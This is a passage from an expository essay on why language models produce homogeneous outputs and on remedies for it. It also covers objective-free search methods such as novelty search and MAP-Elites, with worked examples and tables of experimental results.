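Similarity measures only variety, which is easy to produce if the answers needn't make sense. In the Divergent Association Task, a quick psychological test of creativity, a person names ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program scores the list by the average distance between the words' embeddings. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, gave this test to a range of language models and also scored lists of nouns drawn at random from a dictionary. No family of models beat the random lists at any temperature. The test may work for people, who don't choose their words at random, but it cannot distinguish a creative model from one whose output is merely random.

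Nakajima and colleagues therefore required the ten nouns to relate to a cue word as well as differ from one another. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers included "fragmentation", "harmony", "coalition" and "inclusion". The researchers scored each list for novelty, which is 100 × (1 − cosine similarity) averaged over all pairs of words, and for appropriateness, which is 100 × (1 + cosine similarity) averaged over each word's comparison with the cue. Across 539 cues, the smaller model families generally had the best combination of the two scores, while the more advanced families produced words that fitted the cue better but differed less from one another. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that training and alignment move models in this direction, but they did not test that explanation.

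Part of the trade-off is geometric, because words that all lie close to a cue must also lie fairly close to one another. If seven words have an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the cue, their average similarity with each other cannot be below 0.25, and at 0.8 it cannot be below 0.58. A model that sticks closely to the cue therefore has less room for variety, however inventive it is, and in many tasks a user would prefer the closer fit. The result shows where the advanced models fall on this trade-off, not that they would be unable to produce more distant words if asked.

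### How preference training sharpens a distribution

After its first training, a language model imitates the whole range of its data. Developers then usually train it on human preferences. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices as a numerical reward, and developers adjust the language model to increase that reward while keeping it close to the original. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the variety lost in this training to the annotators' preferences. Cognitive psychologists have found that people tend to prefer familiar text, and Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency, which they call typicality bias, in the preference data that developers use. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, annotators favor answers that were already more probable under the model before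 preference training, even when the alternatives are equally correct, and collecting more preference data does not remove the effect.

A short derivation shows why a mild bias matters. The best compromise between reward and staying close to the original model is

*P*_new(*y|x*) ∝ *P*_old(*y|x*) · exp(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β),

where *r* is the reward and β sets how strongly the training penalizes departures from the original. Suppose several answers are equally good, but annotators still give a bonus of α · log *P*_old(*y|x*) to the more typical ones. Putting this bonus into the formula gives

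*P*_new(*y|x*) ∝ *P*_old(*y|x*)^(1 + α/β).

Training therefore raises each probability to a power greater than one and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If α equals β, the power is two. For example, if three equally good jokes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each square by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The chance that two users get the same joke rises from 38% to 50%.

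Rare answers lose much more probability. An answer that was a thousand times less likely than the most likely answer becomes a million times less likely. Sharpening could also explain why different models give similar answers, if they learned similar distributions from similar data. Jiang and colleagues did not investigate causes, but they mention shared data and training on other models' outputs as further possibilities.

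Squaring the probabilities has the same form as lowering the temperature to 0.5, but raising the temperature does not exactly reverse the effect of preference training, because preference training sharpens the choice between whole answers and temperature acts on one token at a time. A higher temperature makes unusual jokes more likely, but also misspelled or ungrammatical ones.

Chat templates, like preference training, can make a model's outputs less varied. These templates add fixed markers to each conversation to show who is speaking. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the markers alone make a model's stories and other free-form answers more alike, and that a high temperature does not restore the variety. Further training can increase variety as well as reduce it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that outputs can be more varied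 than the target, depending on the model and the dataset, and that fine-tuning (further ordinary training on examples) can bring variety closer to the target whether it was too low or too high.

### Prompts and lists

The easiest remedy is to reword the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt on 15 models and twelve topics. The most effective one told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. A measure of how many independent directions the answers' embeddings take up rose from 43.7 to 120.2. But when a language model sorted the answers by their main idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be chance. The most common idea's share of the answers that could be sorted fell from 48% to about 35%. The sorting model could not sort 20% of the answers to the plain prompt and around 40% of those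 to the strongest rewordings, so the count of ideas is uncertain. Rewording the prompt reliably produced new wording and perhaps a few more ideas.

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for several answers together with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee. A program then draws one answer from the list according to the stated probabilities, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. This sidesteps the sharpening because the model's most likely reply to such a request is a list of several jokes, whereas its most likely reply to a request for one joke is its single most likely joke. In creative writing, Zhang and colleagues measured 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as with a direct request, with no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

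Most of the effect of verbalized sampling may come from asking for a list of answers rather than from asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a prompt that simply asks for all the answers, and measured how much of the range of possible answers each one covered. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, stating the probabilities added little for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which covered 93.8% with them and 92.4% without. It seems to have hurt GPT-4o, which covered 87.2% with them and 92.8% without.

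### Putting the randomness into the input

Verbalized sampling still relies on the model for its randomness. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary sampling introduces randomness at an awkward point, as the model chooses each word. One example is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Its author must have thought of the punchline first and then looked for two things it connects, shoes and spies. A language model writes the words in order, so it has to choose "shoes" and "spies" before it reaches the punchline.

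They turned this into a small artificial task. A hidden network links parent items to their children, and a model must learn, from examples alone, to write two children followed by the parent they share. Its score is the share of its outputs that are valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. During training the parent is easy to predict, because it comes after its two children and is the item linked to both. The model learns this shortcut and never learns to choose a parent in advance, so it has to learn which children go together pair by pair. With 10 parents of 100 children each, there are about 100,000 ordered pairs of siblings to learn, compared with 1,000 links between parents and children.

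Models that learned to predict several tokens at once did nearly five times better on tasks of this kind. Separately, Nagarajan and colleagues put a seed, a string of random characters unrelated to the example, in front of every training example, and gave the model new seeds at test time. The model then produced varied and original outputs even when it always chose the most likely next token. They say they don't understand why this works so well. One of their guesses is that a seed lets the model settle on a single plan at the start, whereas ordinary sampling makes it keep many plans open at every token.

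The method needs special training and has been shown only on toy tasks. *Gacha Decoding*, published in October 2026, removes the need for that training. An external generator supplies random numbers, and the model follows instructions for using them. This gives strong diversity without any randomness in the choice of tokens. The method depends on the model's ability to follow instructions, which improves with post-training, the process most often blamed for the loss of variety.

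In all these methods, the seed or random number makes the answers differ but contains no information about which answers are good. The valid pairs of siblings come from what the model has learned.

### More variety, same best answer

More varied attempts can help when a program can check them. *Exploring More to Solve More* (2026) works with text diffusion models, which fill in a whole text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. When asked for five creative prompts for a picture of a dog, the unmodified model produced five sentences that all ended "with a blue sky in the background". The paper tests a method that makes the texts differ more in meaning as the model generates them. With this method, the prompts described distinct breeds and scenes, and the model also scored higher on programming and mathematics benchmarks.

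Two papers from August 2026 are less encouraging. Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, first tried a sampler that favors improbable words as long as they remain plausible. This roughly doubled the share of four-word sequences that did not occur in the model's training data, but made no detectable difference to the ideas. Interruptions had more effect. Every few hundred tokens, a program inserted the beginning of a new subject, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,", into a text that a model was continuing without any task. A language model that scored short passages for surprise from 0 to 10 rated those from the interrupted texts 1.2 to 1.4 points higher, but none of these texts held together as a whole.

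Ono Filho also tried the interruptions on a problem with a definite score. In online bin packing, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and a rule must put each into a bin while keeping the number of bins small. With interruptions, a model wrote three to four times as many distinct, working rules, but the best of them was no better than the best rule written without interruptions.

The second paper, *Moving the Mean Toward the Known Good, Not Beyond It* (Ono Filho, 2026), tested whether training could do what interruptions could not. A model with 8 billion parameters wrote packing rules, a program scored them, and the model trained on its own better attempts for five rounds. On variants of the problem that it had never trained on, its average rule used 3.9% more bins than the theoretical minimum, down from 5.6% before training. Its best rule stayed at about 3.1%, the level of a standard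 textbook method. On quite different packing problems, the share of its rules that beat the textbook methods fell from 10% to 3.9%. The trained model still had more successes, five against one, because it wrote many more rules, but both counts are very small. Both papers used small models on modest hardware. A later section describes systems with far larger models and many more attempts that have gone beyond textbook methods.

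*Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods for making models more creative. It measured a text's novelty by how many of its four-word sequences are missing from the Pile, a large text collection from 2020, and measured quality separately on the most novel quarter of each benchmark. Most of the methods raised novelty but lowered quality. Doubling the temperature raised novelty by 37% and cut quality on the novel quarter by 55%. The worst results came from CRPO, a training method that lowered quality on the novel quarter by more than 70%. CRPO explicitly rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness, according to the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026).

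Only min-p sampling improved that quality, by 18%, and it reduced novelty by 16%. Min-p discards tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one, and it is the method intended to increase variety that had failed in *Artificial Hivemind*. Schaeffer and colleagues argue from its inventors' own data that min-p never increased variety. If they are right, its failure is not evidence about other remedies. The results of Wang and colleagues also suggest that min-p does not increase variety, but they tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their measure of novelty counts only new wording.

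### Measuring the rare answers

The experiments so far show what a model produces in tens or hundreds of attempts. Finding out whether it could produce a particular idea with a one-in-a-billion chance would take around a billion attempts and a way to check them all. In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) use a less demanding method. They give a model hints until it arrives at the idea, then calculate how likely it would have been to guess all the hints.

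The procedure resembles Twenty Questions. One language model, the generator, has to arrive at the main idea of a research paper it has never seen. A second model, the guide, has a summary of the paper.

1. The generator makes a bid. This is a multiple-choice question together with a probability for each answer, and the probabilities add up to one.
2. The guide picks an answer. If the generator had given that answer a probability of *p*, the hint costs −log₂ *p* bits. An answer with a probability of one half costs one bit, and an answer with a probability of one eighth costs three.
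3. The generator reasons further with this answer and makes another bid, until it is ready to submit an idea.
4. A third model, the judge, decides whether the submitted idea matches the paper's. If it accepts the idea in only some of its evaluations, this adds to the cost. For example, acceptance in two out of three adds 0.58 bits.

The total, *K*, is the number of bits of guidance the generator needed. The guide can communicate only by choosing among the answers offered, so *K* includes all the information it gives the generator.

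Wen and colleagues illustrate this with ResNet, a 2015 design for image-recognition networks. Its central idea is to add shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, so that the layer only has to learn a correction. In the example, which uses invented probabilities, the generator first produces a question about which field the idea belongs to, and assigns 0.45 to language processing, 0.25 to robotics and 0.30 to computer vision. The guide picks computer vision, which supplies −log₂ 0.30, or 1.74 bits, of information. After two more questions, the generator outputs the idea of learning corrections with shortcuts, and the judge accepts it. The three answers supply 7.38 bits in all.

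Now remove the guide and let a program draw each answer at random, using the generator's own probabilities. The chance of drawing exactly the answers that the guide picked is the product of their probabilities. Each cost is a negative logarithm, so adding the costs corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, and the product is 2^−*K*. For ResNet this is 2^−7.38, or about 1 in 167. The generator would then continue just as it did with the guide and reach the same idea. It might also reach the idea through other questions or in other words, so the true chance can only be higher. Costs vary from run to run, and the theorem covers this by averaging over guided runs:

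*P*(success without guidance) ≥ E[2^−*K*] ≥ 2^−E[*K*].

A clumsy guide or badly chosen questions raise *K* and make the bound weaker, but they cannot make it false.

### What 70 bits buys

Wen and colleagues applied the method to 87 deep-learning papers that had topped a daily popularity list between May and September 2026. They excluded papers that any of the generators could recall from the title. The stricter of two standards required a submission to identify both the paper's central object, such as its method, and the mechanism that defines it.

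In one example run, the target was SkillNet, a shared library of skills for AI agents. The first 11.9 bits identified the field as memory and knowledge for language agents. By 32.8 bits the generator had the idea of a library of reusable skills, and by 48.2 bits it had the idea of a shared hub where a language model checks contributions. It still lacked a structure that relates the skills to one another. Further hints supplied the term "skill ontology", and the judge accepted the proposal at 64.1 bits.

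| System | Median cost in bits | Implied lower bound on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Three models combined | 55.8 | 1 in 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69.9 | 1 in 10²¹ |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4 | 1 in 2 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.6 | 1 in 4 × 10²¹ |
| GLM 5.3 | 102.4 | 1 in 7 × 10³⁰ |

For comparison, gzip, a standard file-compression program, needed a median of 5,712 bits to store the summary of a paper's idea. This comparison favors the language models, because gzip has to reproduce every word and they only have to produce the gist. Wen and colleagues could make a fairer comparison with GLM 5.3, because its weights are public and they could calculate its probability for each word. It needed 1,147 bits to reproduce the summary exactly and 102 to arrive at the idea, so most of the information in a summary is evidently about how to phrase it.

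The figures of 1 in 10²¹ and 1 in 6 × 10¹⁶ are lower bounds on the chance of producing one particular idea. At a billion attempts per second, a system whose chance was exactly 1 in 10²¹ would need over 30,000 years on average to produce that idea, and one with a chance of 1 in 6 × 10¹⁶ would need about two. Wen and colleagues warn against reading the bounds as a threshold that a model must reach before it can have good ideas. A model can have a good idea even if each particular one is very unlikely, just as it can write a good page even though the probability of that exact page is minute. How often it produces some good idea depends on how many good ideas there are and on their combined probability, and Priced Guidance doesn't measure either.

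It also doesn't measure whether the model would recognize the idea, which was Sutton's objection. The guide and the judge both know the target, but an unguided generator that happened to produce it would have no such help in recognizing it. A later section covers how well people and models rate research ideas.

In the successful runs of Claude Opus 5, an average of 44 out of 72 bits went to keywords, which supplied concepts the model was missing. Often none of the phrases the generator offered was right, and it had to guess the first two letters of the right one. These letter hints made up a fifth of the keyword selections but used 45% of the keyword bits. Wen and colleagues conclude that the concepts a model needs typically lie outside its first guesses. This fits a sharpened distribution, in which the model can work with an unusual concept once someone names it but rarely produces it unprompted.

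Yet post-training improved the results. GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3 share the same pretraining but differ in their post-training. On a separate set of 40 papers, under the more lenient standard, the median fell from 100.6 bits for GLM 5.2 to 53.4 for GLM 5.3. Post-training can apparently make a model's metaphors more alike and still bring it closer to new research ideas. But GLM 5.3 may instead ask better questions, which would raise the lower bound on the probability much more than the true probability.

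Combining three generators also helped. Picking one of them at random takes only 1.6 bits, and the combination saved 14.1 bits compared with the best single model, which raises the lower bound by a factor of about 18,000. Models that agree on the river may therefore still differ in which rare ideas they can produce. Some of the gain comes from having an extra try, since combining two runs of Claude Opus 5 on the set of 40 papers also saved 2.2 bits.

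Ordinary prompts are also guidance, so the same accounting applies to them. Seventy bits is about as much information as 15 random letters. An expert who asks a model for "a skill ontology for a shared agent library" has already supplied most of SkillNet's main idea, so even a good answer would be weak evidence that the model could have thought of SkillNet by itself.

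## Searching without a target through novelty search and quality-diversity

A prompt that describes an idea more precisely leaves the model less to contribute. One alternative is to search without describing the result. Kenneth Stanley and his students began experimenting with such searches in 2007, before language models could write useful programs, and many later open-ended systems build on what they learned.

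### Breeding pictures

They started with Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011). A visitor sees 15 pictures and selects the ones they like. A program combines and randomly alters those to make 15 new pictures, and the visitor selects again. When they are satisfied, they can publish a picture, and anyone else can continue breeding from it.

Picbreeder draws each picture with a small network of mathematical functions, such as sine waves and bell curves. It doesn't use a generative model or any training images. The network calculates the brightness of each pixel from the pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the center. A bell curve applied to the horizontal position, for example, gives a bright vertical band that fades equally on both sides. The first networks are tiny, but the algorithm that alters them, NEAT (NeuroEvolution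 of Augmenting Topologies), sometimes adds a function or a connection, so later pictures can be more complicated.

In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley calls the space of possible pictures "desolate" because almost all random networks produce much the same meaningless patterns. Yet users found faces, animals, landscapes and planets in it, and by August 2010 they had published more than 7,500 pictures. Sessions averaged about 20 generations, but the average published picture had 151 generations behind it because users built on one another's work.

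Stanley's own best-known find is a car, which he bred from another user's picture of an alien's face. He had selected the picture because he wanted more alien faces, but after some generations the eyes moved down and turned into wheels. He argues that he could only have found the car by not looking for one, since nobody looking for a car would have selected the alien.

The alien's face was a stepping stone, an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable, often without resembling it. A search that scores candidates by how close they are to an objective can miss such stepping stones. A program that scored pictures by their resemblance to a car would probably have preferred any wide, dark blob to the alien's face and discarded the picture that led to the car. Researchers call it deception when pursuing a better score leads the search away from its objective.

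The users' ratings suggest that the car was not an isolated case. Top-rated pictures had an average of 0.37 top-rated children, compared with 0.09 for pictures in general, so they were better starting points. But most top-rated pictures did not have a top-rated parent, so if the site had kept only top-rated pictures, it would have lost the parents of most later ones.

### Making the skull a target

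Another chain of users arrived at a picture of a skull after 74 generations, through pictures that look like a crescent, a donut and a dish. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether Picbreeder's algorithm could find the skull again when the skull was the objective. A program replaced the user and selected the pictures most similar to the target, comparing the brightness of each pixel and the differences between neighboring pixels. It chose from 150 pictures per generation, ten times as many as a user sees, for up to 30,000 generations. Woolley and Stanley ran the search 20 times for each of six Picbreeder images, including the skull.

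| Target | Generations in Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Even the successful runs produced needlessly complex networks. The original Crescent network has seven connections, and the rediscovered ones had 26 on average. Woolley and Stanley explain that the program rewarded each small patch that matched the target better, so the search added one piece to the network for each patch and never found the simple structure that produces the whole picture.

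Comparing pixels may be a poor way to judge resemblance, but it worked when the problem was easy. When Woolley and Stanley gave the program the correct network structure for the Simple picture, leaving only five numbers to adjust, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They argue that a better measure of resemblance would have done worse on the skull, because it would have penalized the donut and the dish more heavily. A measure that rewarded left-right symmetry might have kept some of the skull's ancestors, but a designer would need to know something about the path to the skull to choose that measure.

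The experiment shows that resemblance was a bad guide to the skull, but not that a search without an objective would find the skull again. Picbreeder's users found it once, and Woolley and Stanley say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed it again from scratch. The users only had to reach some picture they liked, which is far easier than reaching one particular picture. Woolley and Stanley accept this and propose judging such algorithms by the variety of what they discover, since evolution never produced the same organism twice either.

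Picbreeder also involved a lot of evaluation, even though it had no overall objective, because users judged every generation by taste. As with Bennett Miller's choice of images, their selections supplied little of the detail. If each user picked one picture out of 15, the selections over 74 generations supplied at most about 290 bits for a skull image of 16,384 pixels. But the users decided which half-formed patterns were worth keeping. A later section describes what happened when AI models replaced them.

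### Rewarding difference alone

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, replaced the users' taste with something a program can calculate. They reasoned that anything unlike what came before might be a stepping stone, so a search could reward candidates for being different and ignore progress altogether. Their algorithm, novelty search, works as follows:

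1. A designer chooses a way to describe a candidate's behavior in numbers. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the position where it stopped.
2. The program tries out a candidate *x* and records its behavior.
3. It finds the *k* most similar behaviors in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones, μ₁ to μₖ. The candidate's novelty is its average distance from them: ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) · Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ).
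4. If the novelty exceeds a threshold, the program adds the behavior to the archive permanently.
5. The candidates with the highest novelty reproduce, with random changes, and the program returns to step 2.

The objective has only one role, which is to tell the program when to stop.

Suppose *k* is 2, and four earlier robots stopped at (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (6, 2). Robot A stops at (3, 3). Its two nearest neighbors are each 1 unit away, so its novelty is 1. Robot B stops at (6, 6), where the nearest neighbors are 4 and 5 units away, so its novelty is 4.5. If the goal is at (3, 5), A is 2 units from it and B is about 3.2. A search for the goal would select A, even if a wall stood between A and the goal, while novelty search selects B. With a threshold of 3, B also enters the archive, and a later robot that stopped in the same place would score only (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

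In their experiments, Lehman and Stanley set *k* to 15 and started the threshold at 3. The program lowered the threshold by 5% whenever none of 2,500 consecutive candidates entered the archive, and raised it by 20% if more than four did. This kept the archive growing at a moderate pace.

Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search is unlikely to wander forever because there are far fewer behaviors than candidates. Many different networks, for example, steer a robot into the same corner. Once the archive contains the easy ways of hitting a wall, a robot can only do something new by avoiding the walls, which takes some skill. They suggest that the same approach could work for checkers. A beginner program loses every game against a world-class opponent, so it can't use its number of wins to guide improvement, but it could look for new ways to lose until it had tried them all.

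### Two mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on two simulated mazes with dead ends near the goal. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that showed the direction of the goal, and a small neural network steered it. In one version of the experiment, the robots that stopped closest to the goal reproduced. In another, the most novel robots did. A third version chose parents at random. Everything else stayed the same, and each version had 40 runs of up to 250,000 attempts per maze. Lehman and Stanley counted how many of the runs produced a robot that reached the goal:

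| Basis for selection | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, selecting for the objective worked no better than picking parents at random. Novelty search did better than random selection, so its success didn't come just from trying many things. In the medium maze, selecting for the objective did work, but it took about 56,000 attempts, compared with 18,000 for novelty search. The networks that succeeded under novelty search were also smaller, with an average of 25 connections compared with 67.

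The result also held for walking, where novelty is harder to measure than in a maze. Stanley and colleagues recall that novelty search started with two-legged robots that could not walk and produced ones that could, and that these walked better on average than robots selected for distance. Over 50 runs of each method, novelty search's robots covered an average of 4.0 meters in 15 simulated seconds, compared with 2.9 for robots selected for distance. Its best robot went 13.7 meters, twice as far as the best robot selected for distance. A search for distance tends to favor robots that fall forward as far as possible, and it discards early attempts at swinging the legs, which usually end in a fall.

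### The argument against objectives

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman extend this result to science funding, education and most of modern life. They argue that the stepping stones to a great achievement don't resemble it, so measuring progress towards an ambitious objective is misleading. They think people should instead collect interesting stepping stones for their own sake. One of their examples is rock and roll, which came from jazz and blues although nobody in the early twentieth century was trying to invent it.

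Examples like this can't show how often objectives fail, because we mostly remember the successes. Many musicians played whatever they liked without starting a new genre, and many people achieved what they had planned. *Review Essay*, a discussion of the book, offers the moon landings as an obvious counterexample. It notes that Stanley and Lehman accept that modest objectives can work, but consider any ambitious objective deceptive by nature, since it wouldn't be ambitious if the path to it were easy to see and follow.

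This defense makes the thesis hard to test. If "ambitious" means that nobody can see the path, then aiming straight at an ambitious objective will fail almost by definition, and a defender can reclassify any planned success as modest. The moon landings fit the defense fairly well, since rockets had already carried people into space when the United States adopted the objective in 1961. The proofs of famous conjectures in a later section fit less well, because the AI systems started from the exact statement to be proved, and few people would have called that objective modest beforehand. A defender could reply that mathematicians had developed many of the necessary concepts for other purposes. That is plausible, but it makes the thesis a claim about where the ingredients of a discovery come from, and an objective could still help in combining them.

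The experiments support a narrower conclusion, that objectives fail when the path to them is deceptive. In the medium maze, selecting for closeness to the goal succeeded every time. Lehman and Stanley also admit that novelty search does not tend to improve a solution after finding it, and suggest refining its results with an ordinary search. In 2011 they warned readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better" than searching for an objective. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), which evolved groups of cooperating robots, the best solutions from novelty search behaved the same way as the best ones from an objective-based search, although novelty search also found a wider range of others.

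### When there are too many ways to be new

Novelty search also works less well when there are many easy ways to be different. In 2011 its inventors removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that a robot could wander into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. A robot could always stop somewhere new by drifting in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about mazes. The objective-based search solved it in 2 of 100 runs.

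Novelty search had a similar problem in the swarm experiments when the researchers described each group of robots by four features. It found many combinations of energy, movement and distance from the charging station, but performed relatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to the much larger space of behaviors and the lack of correlation among the features. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) evolved predators and prey against each other and divided their possible behaviors into 625 regions. The version with the most novelty explored the whole space most evenly, but not the regions that contained good solutions, and its scores were lower. A version that combined novelty with a minimum standard of performance explored those regions much better.

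A long description of behavior doesn't always hurt novelty search. In the walled maze, the inventors also tried recording a robot's position 200 times along its route, which gives 400 numbers instead of two, and novelty search did about as well as before. It matters more whether candidates can easily differ in ways that are irrelevant to the task. Walls make such differences harder to produce, and a short description can leave them out.

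Novelty search removes the objective from selection, but a person still has to use knowledge of the problem to choose a good description. *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out that both the diversity novelty search achieves and the final reward depend on that person's beliefs. Describing a robot by where it stops works partly because the goal is also a place, so reaching it is bound to count as new at some point. If the designer had counted left turns instead, a robot that reached the goal might have looked the same as one that went in circles. When the inventors described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39, because a robot in a dead end counted as the same as one equally far from the goal on a promising route.

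### Competing only with similar candidates

Quality-diversity methods reintroduce performance as a criterion, but they keep the best example of each of many different kinds instead of a single overall winner. In Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), a researcher gives the example of searching for a restaurant in San Francisco. An ordinary search might return the restaurant with the best reviews, while a quality-diversity search might return the best-reviewed restaurant at each price in each neighborhood.

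Lehman and Stanley introduced an early version, novelty search with local competition, in 2011. Mouret and Clune explain the reasoning behind it in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). If butterflies, bacteria, bears and badgers all compete on speed, the slow kinds disappear, and the search can't show what a fast butterfly looks like. The algorithm therefore scores each candidate on its distance from the 15 most similar candidates, as in novelty search, and on how well it performs compared with those 15. A candidate with mediocre overall performance can thus survive if it is unusual or if it outperforms similar candidates.

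Mouret and Clune think this algorithm is needlessly complicated. It keeps both a population and an archive, and the rewards shift constantly as regions fill up. A search may move to an empty region, crowd it, and then return to the region it left. Their simpler method, MAP-Elites, divides the space of behaviors into cells and keeps only the best candidate found so far in each, called an elite.

### MAP-Elites on a small grid

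A user chooses a measure of performance and a few features in which solutions should vary. Suppose the solutions are robots, performance is speed in centimeters per second, and the features are height and weight. With three classes of height and two of weight, the map has six cells. The program starts with a few random robots and places each in its cell:

- A short, light robot with a speed of 4 goes into an empty cell.
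- Another short, light robot has a speed of 3. The cell already contains a faster one, so the program discards it.
- A medium, heavy robot with a speed of 5 goes into an empty cell.

From then on, the program repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of its robot, tests the copy, and places it by the same rule. Four rounds might go like this:

1. It alters the medium, heavy robot and gets a tall, heavy one with a speed of 2. This is the slowest robot so far, but its cell is empty, so it stays.
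2. It alters the short, light robot and gets another short, light one with a speed of 6, which replaces its parent.
3. It alters the slow, tall, heavy robot and gets a tall, light one with a speed of 9, the fastest so far.
4. It alters the robot with a speed of 9 and gets a medium, heavy one with a speed of 3. The robot already in that cell has a speed of 5, so the program discards the new one.

The map now looks like this:

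| | Short | Medium | Tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 6 | empty | 9 |
| Heavy | empty | 5 | 2 |

The fastest robot came from the slowest one, which an algorithm that kept only the two fastest robots would have discarded in the first round.

Mouret and Clune score such a map in four ways. Suppose no run of any algorithm has ever produced a short, heavy robot, perhaps because it is physically impossible, so that cell doesn't count. The best speeds anyone has found in the other five cells are 8 for short and light, 7 for medium and light, 10 for tall and light, 5 for medium and heavy, and 4 for tall and heavy.

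- **Coverage** is the share of possible cells that the run filled: 4 out of 5, or 0.8.
- **Precision** compares each robot with the best known one in its cell and averages over the filled cells. The ratios are 0.75, 0.9, 1 and 0.5, so precision is about 0.79.
- **Global reliability** averages the same ratios over all five cells and counts the empty one as zero, which gives 0.63.
- **Global performance** ignores variety and compares the fastest robot in the map with the fastest known anywhere: 9 out of 10, or 0.9.

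An ordinary search can do well on the last measure but badly on coverage, while random sampling can easily do the reverse. Mouret and Clune consider global reliability the most important measure because it requires both quality and variety.

### What MAP-Elites found

Mouret and Clune's main test used small neural networks that receive a pattern of eight black or white pixels. The task is to detect whether the left and right halves both contain an object, and a network's performance is the percentage of correct answers over all 256 patterns. The map had 512 by 512 cells, or about 262,000. One feature was a measure of a network's total wiring, which rises with the length of its connections, and the other was how far the network divides into separate modules. They compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition, and random sampling. They ran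 each method 20 times, with the same number of attempts per run.

MAP-Elites scored significantly higher on all four measures. Surprisingly, this included global performance, even though the ordinary algorithm searched only for the single best network. Mouret and Clune think this is probably because the problem is deceptive. When they traced the ancestry of four randomly chosen elites, the lineages often passed through many distant parts of the map.

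Nguyen and colleagues, whom Mouret and Clune cite, found more direct evidence that solutions from one cell help the search in others. MAP-Elites produced better solutions in each cell than a separate search for that cell did. If pursuing variety had only divided the search effort among cells, the separate searches should have done at least as well.

The comparison between algorithms is less certain. Mouret and Clune published the results as a preliminary draft and planned to redo every experiment. Random sampling filled more cells than novelty search with local competition. They couldn't explain this result and wanted to check it with other settings. Novelty search with local competition may have been badly tuned for this problem.

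Researchers can also use a map to answer questions that a single best design can't. Clune and others had earlier evolved soft-bodied robots from several materials, including a stiff one similar to bone, but the search rarely used it. Rewarding bone directly might have produced robots with too much of it. If the amount of bone is a feature of the map, MAP-Elites can look for the fastest robot at every level. According to *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017), researchers have also used the method to design images that fool neural networks and to develop controllers for robots that adapt to damage. A robot with a broken leg can choose from a stored collection of ways to walk, some of which may not depend on that leg.

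### The limits of a fixed map

MAP-Elites has to test many candidates. With ten divisions per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million, so a detailed description of behavior becomes impractical. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Mouret, 2018) describes two ways to reduce the computation. One is to replace the grid with a chosen number of cells spread across the feature space, however many dimensions it has. The other is to concentrate the search on a small part of the space of possible designs, which is possible because successful designs of very different kinds tend to have much in common.

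A more basic limit is that the user decides in advance what counts as a different kind. In the example, MAP-Elites can find a fast robot of every height and weight, but it will never add a cell for robots that fly. If it happened to build a flying robot, it would put that robot in the cell for its height and weight, and keep it only if it was faster than the robot already there. Once every cell contains the best possible robot, there is nothing left to find. Quality-diversity methods can therefore produce many new solutions that their designers may not have foreseen, but the user still sets the problem. POET, an algorithm described in a later section, generates new problems as it runs.

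### Quality-diversity in 2026

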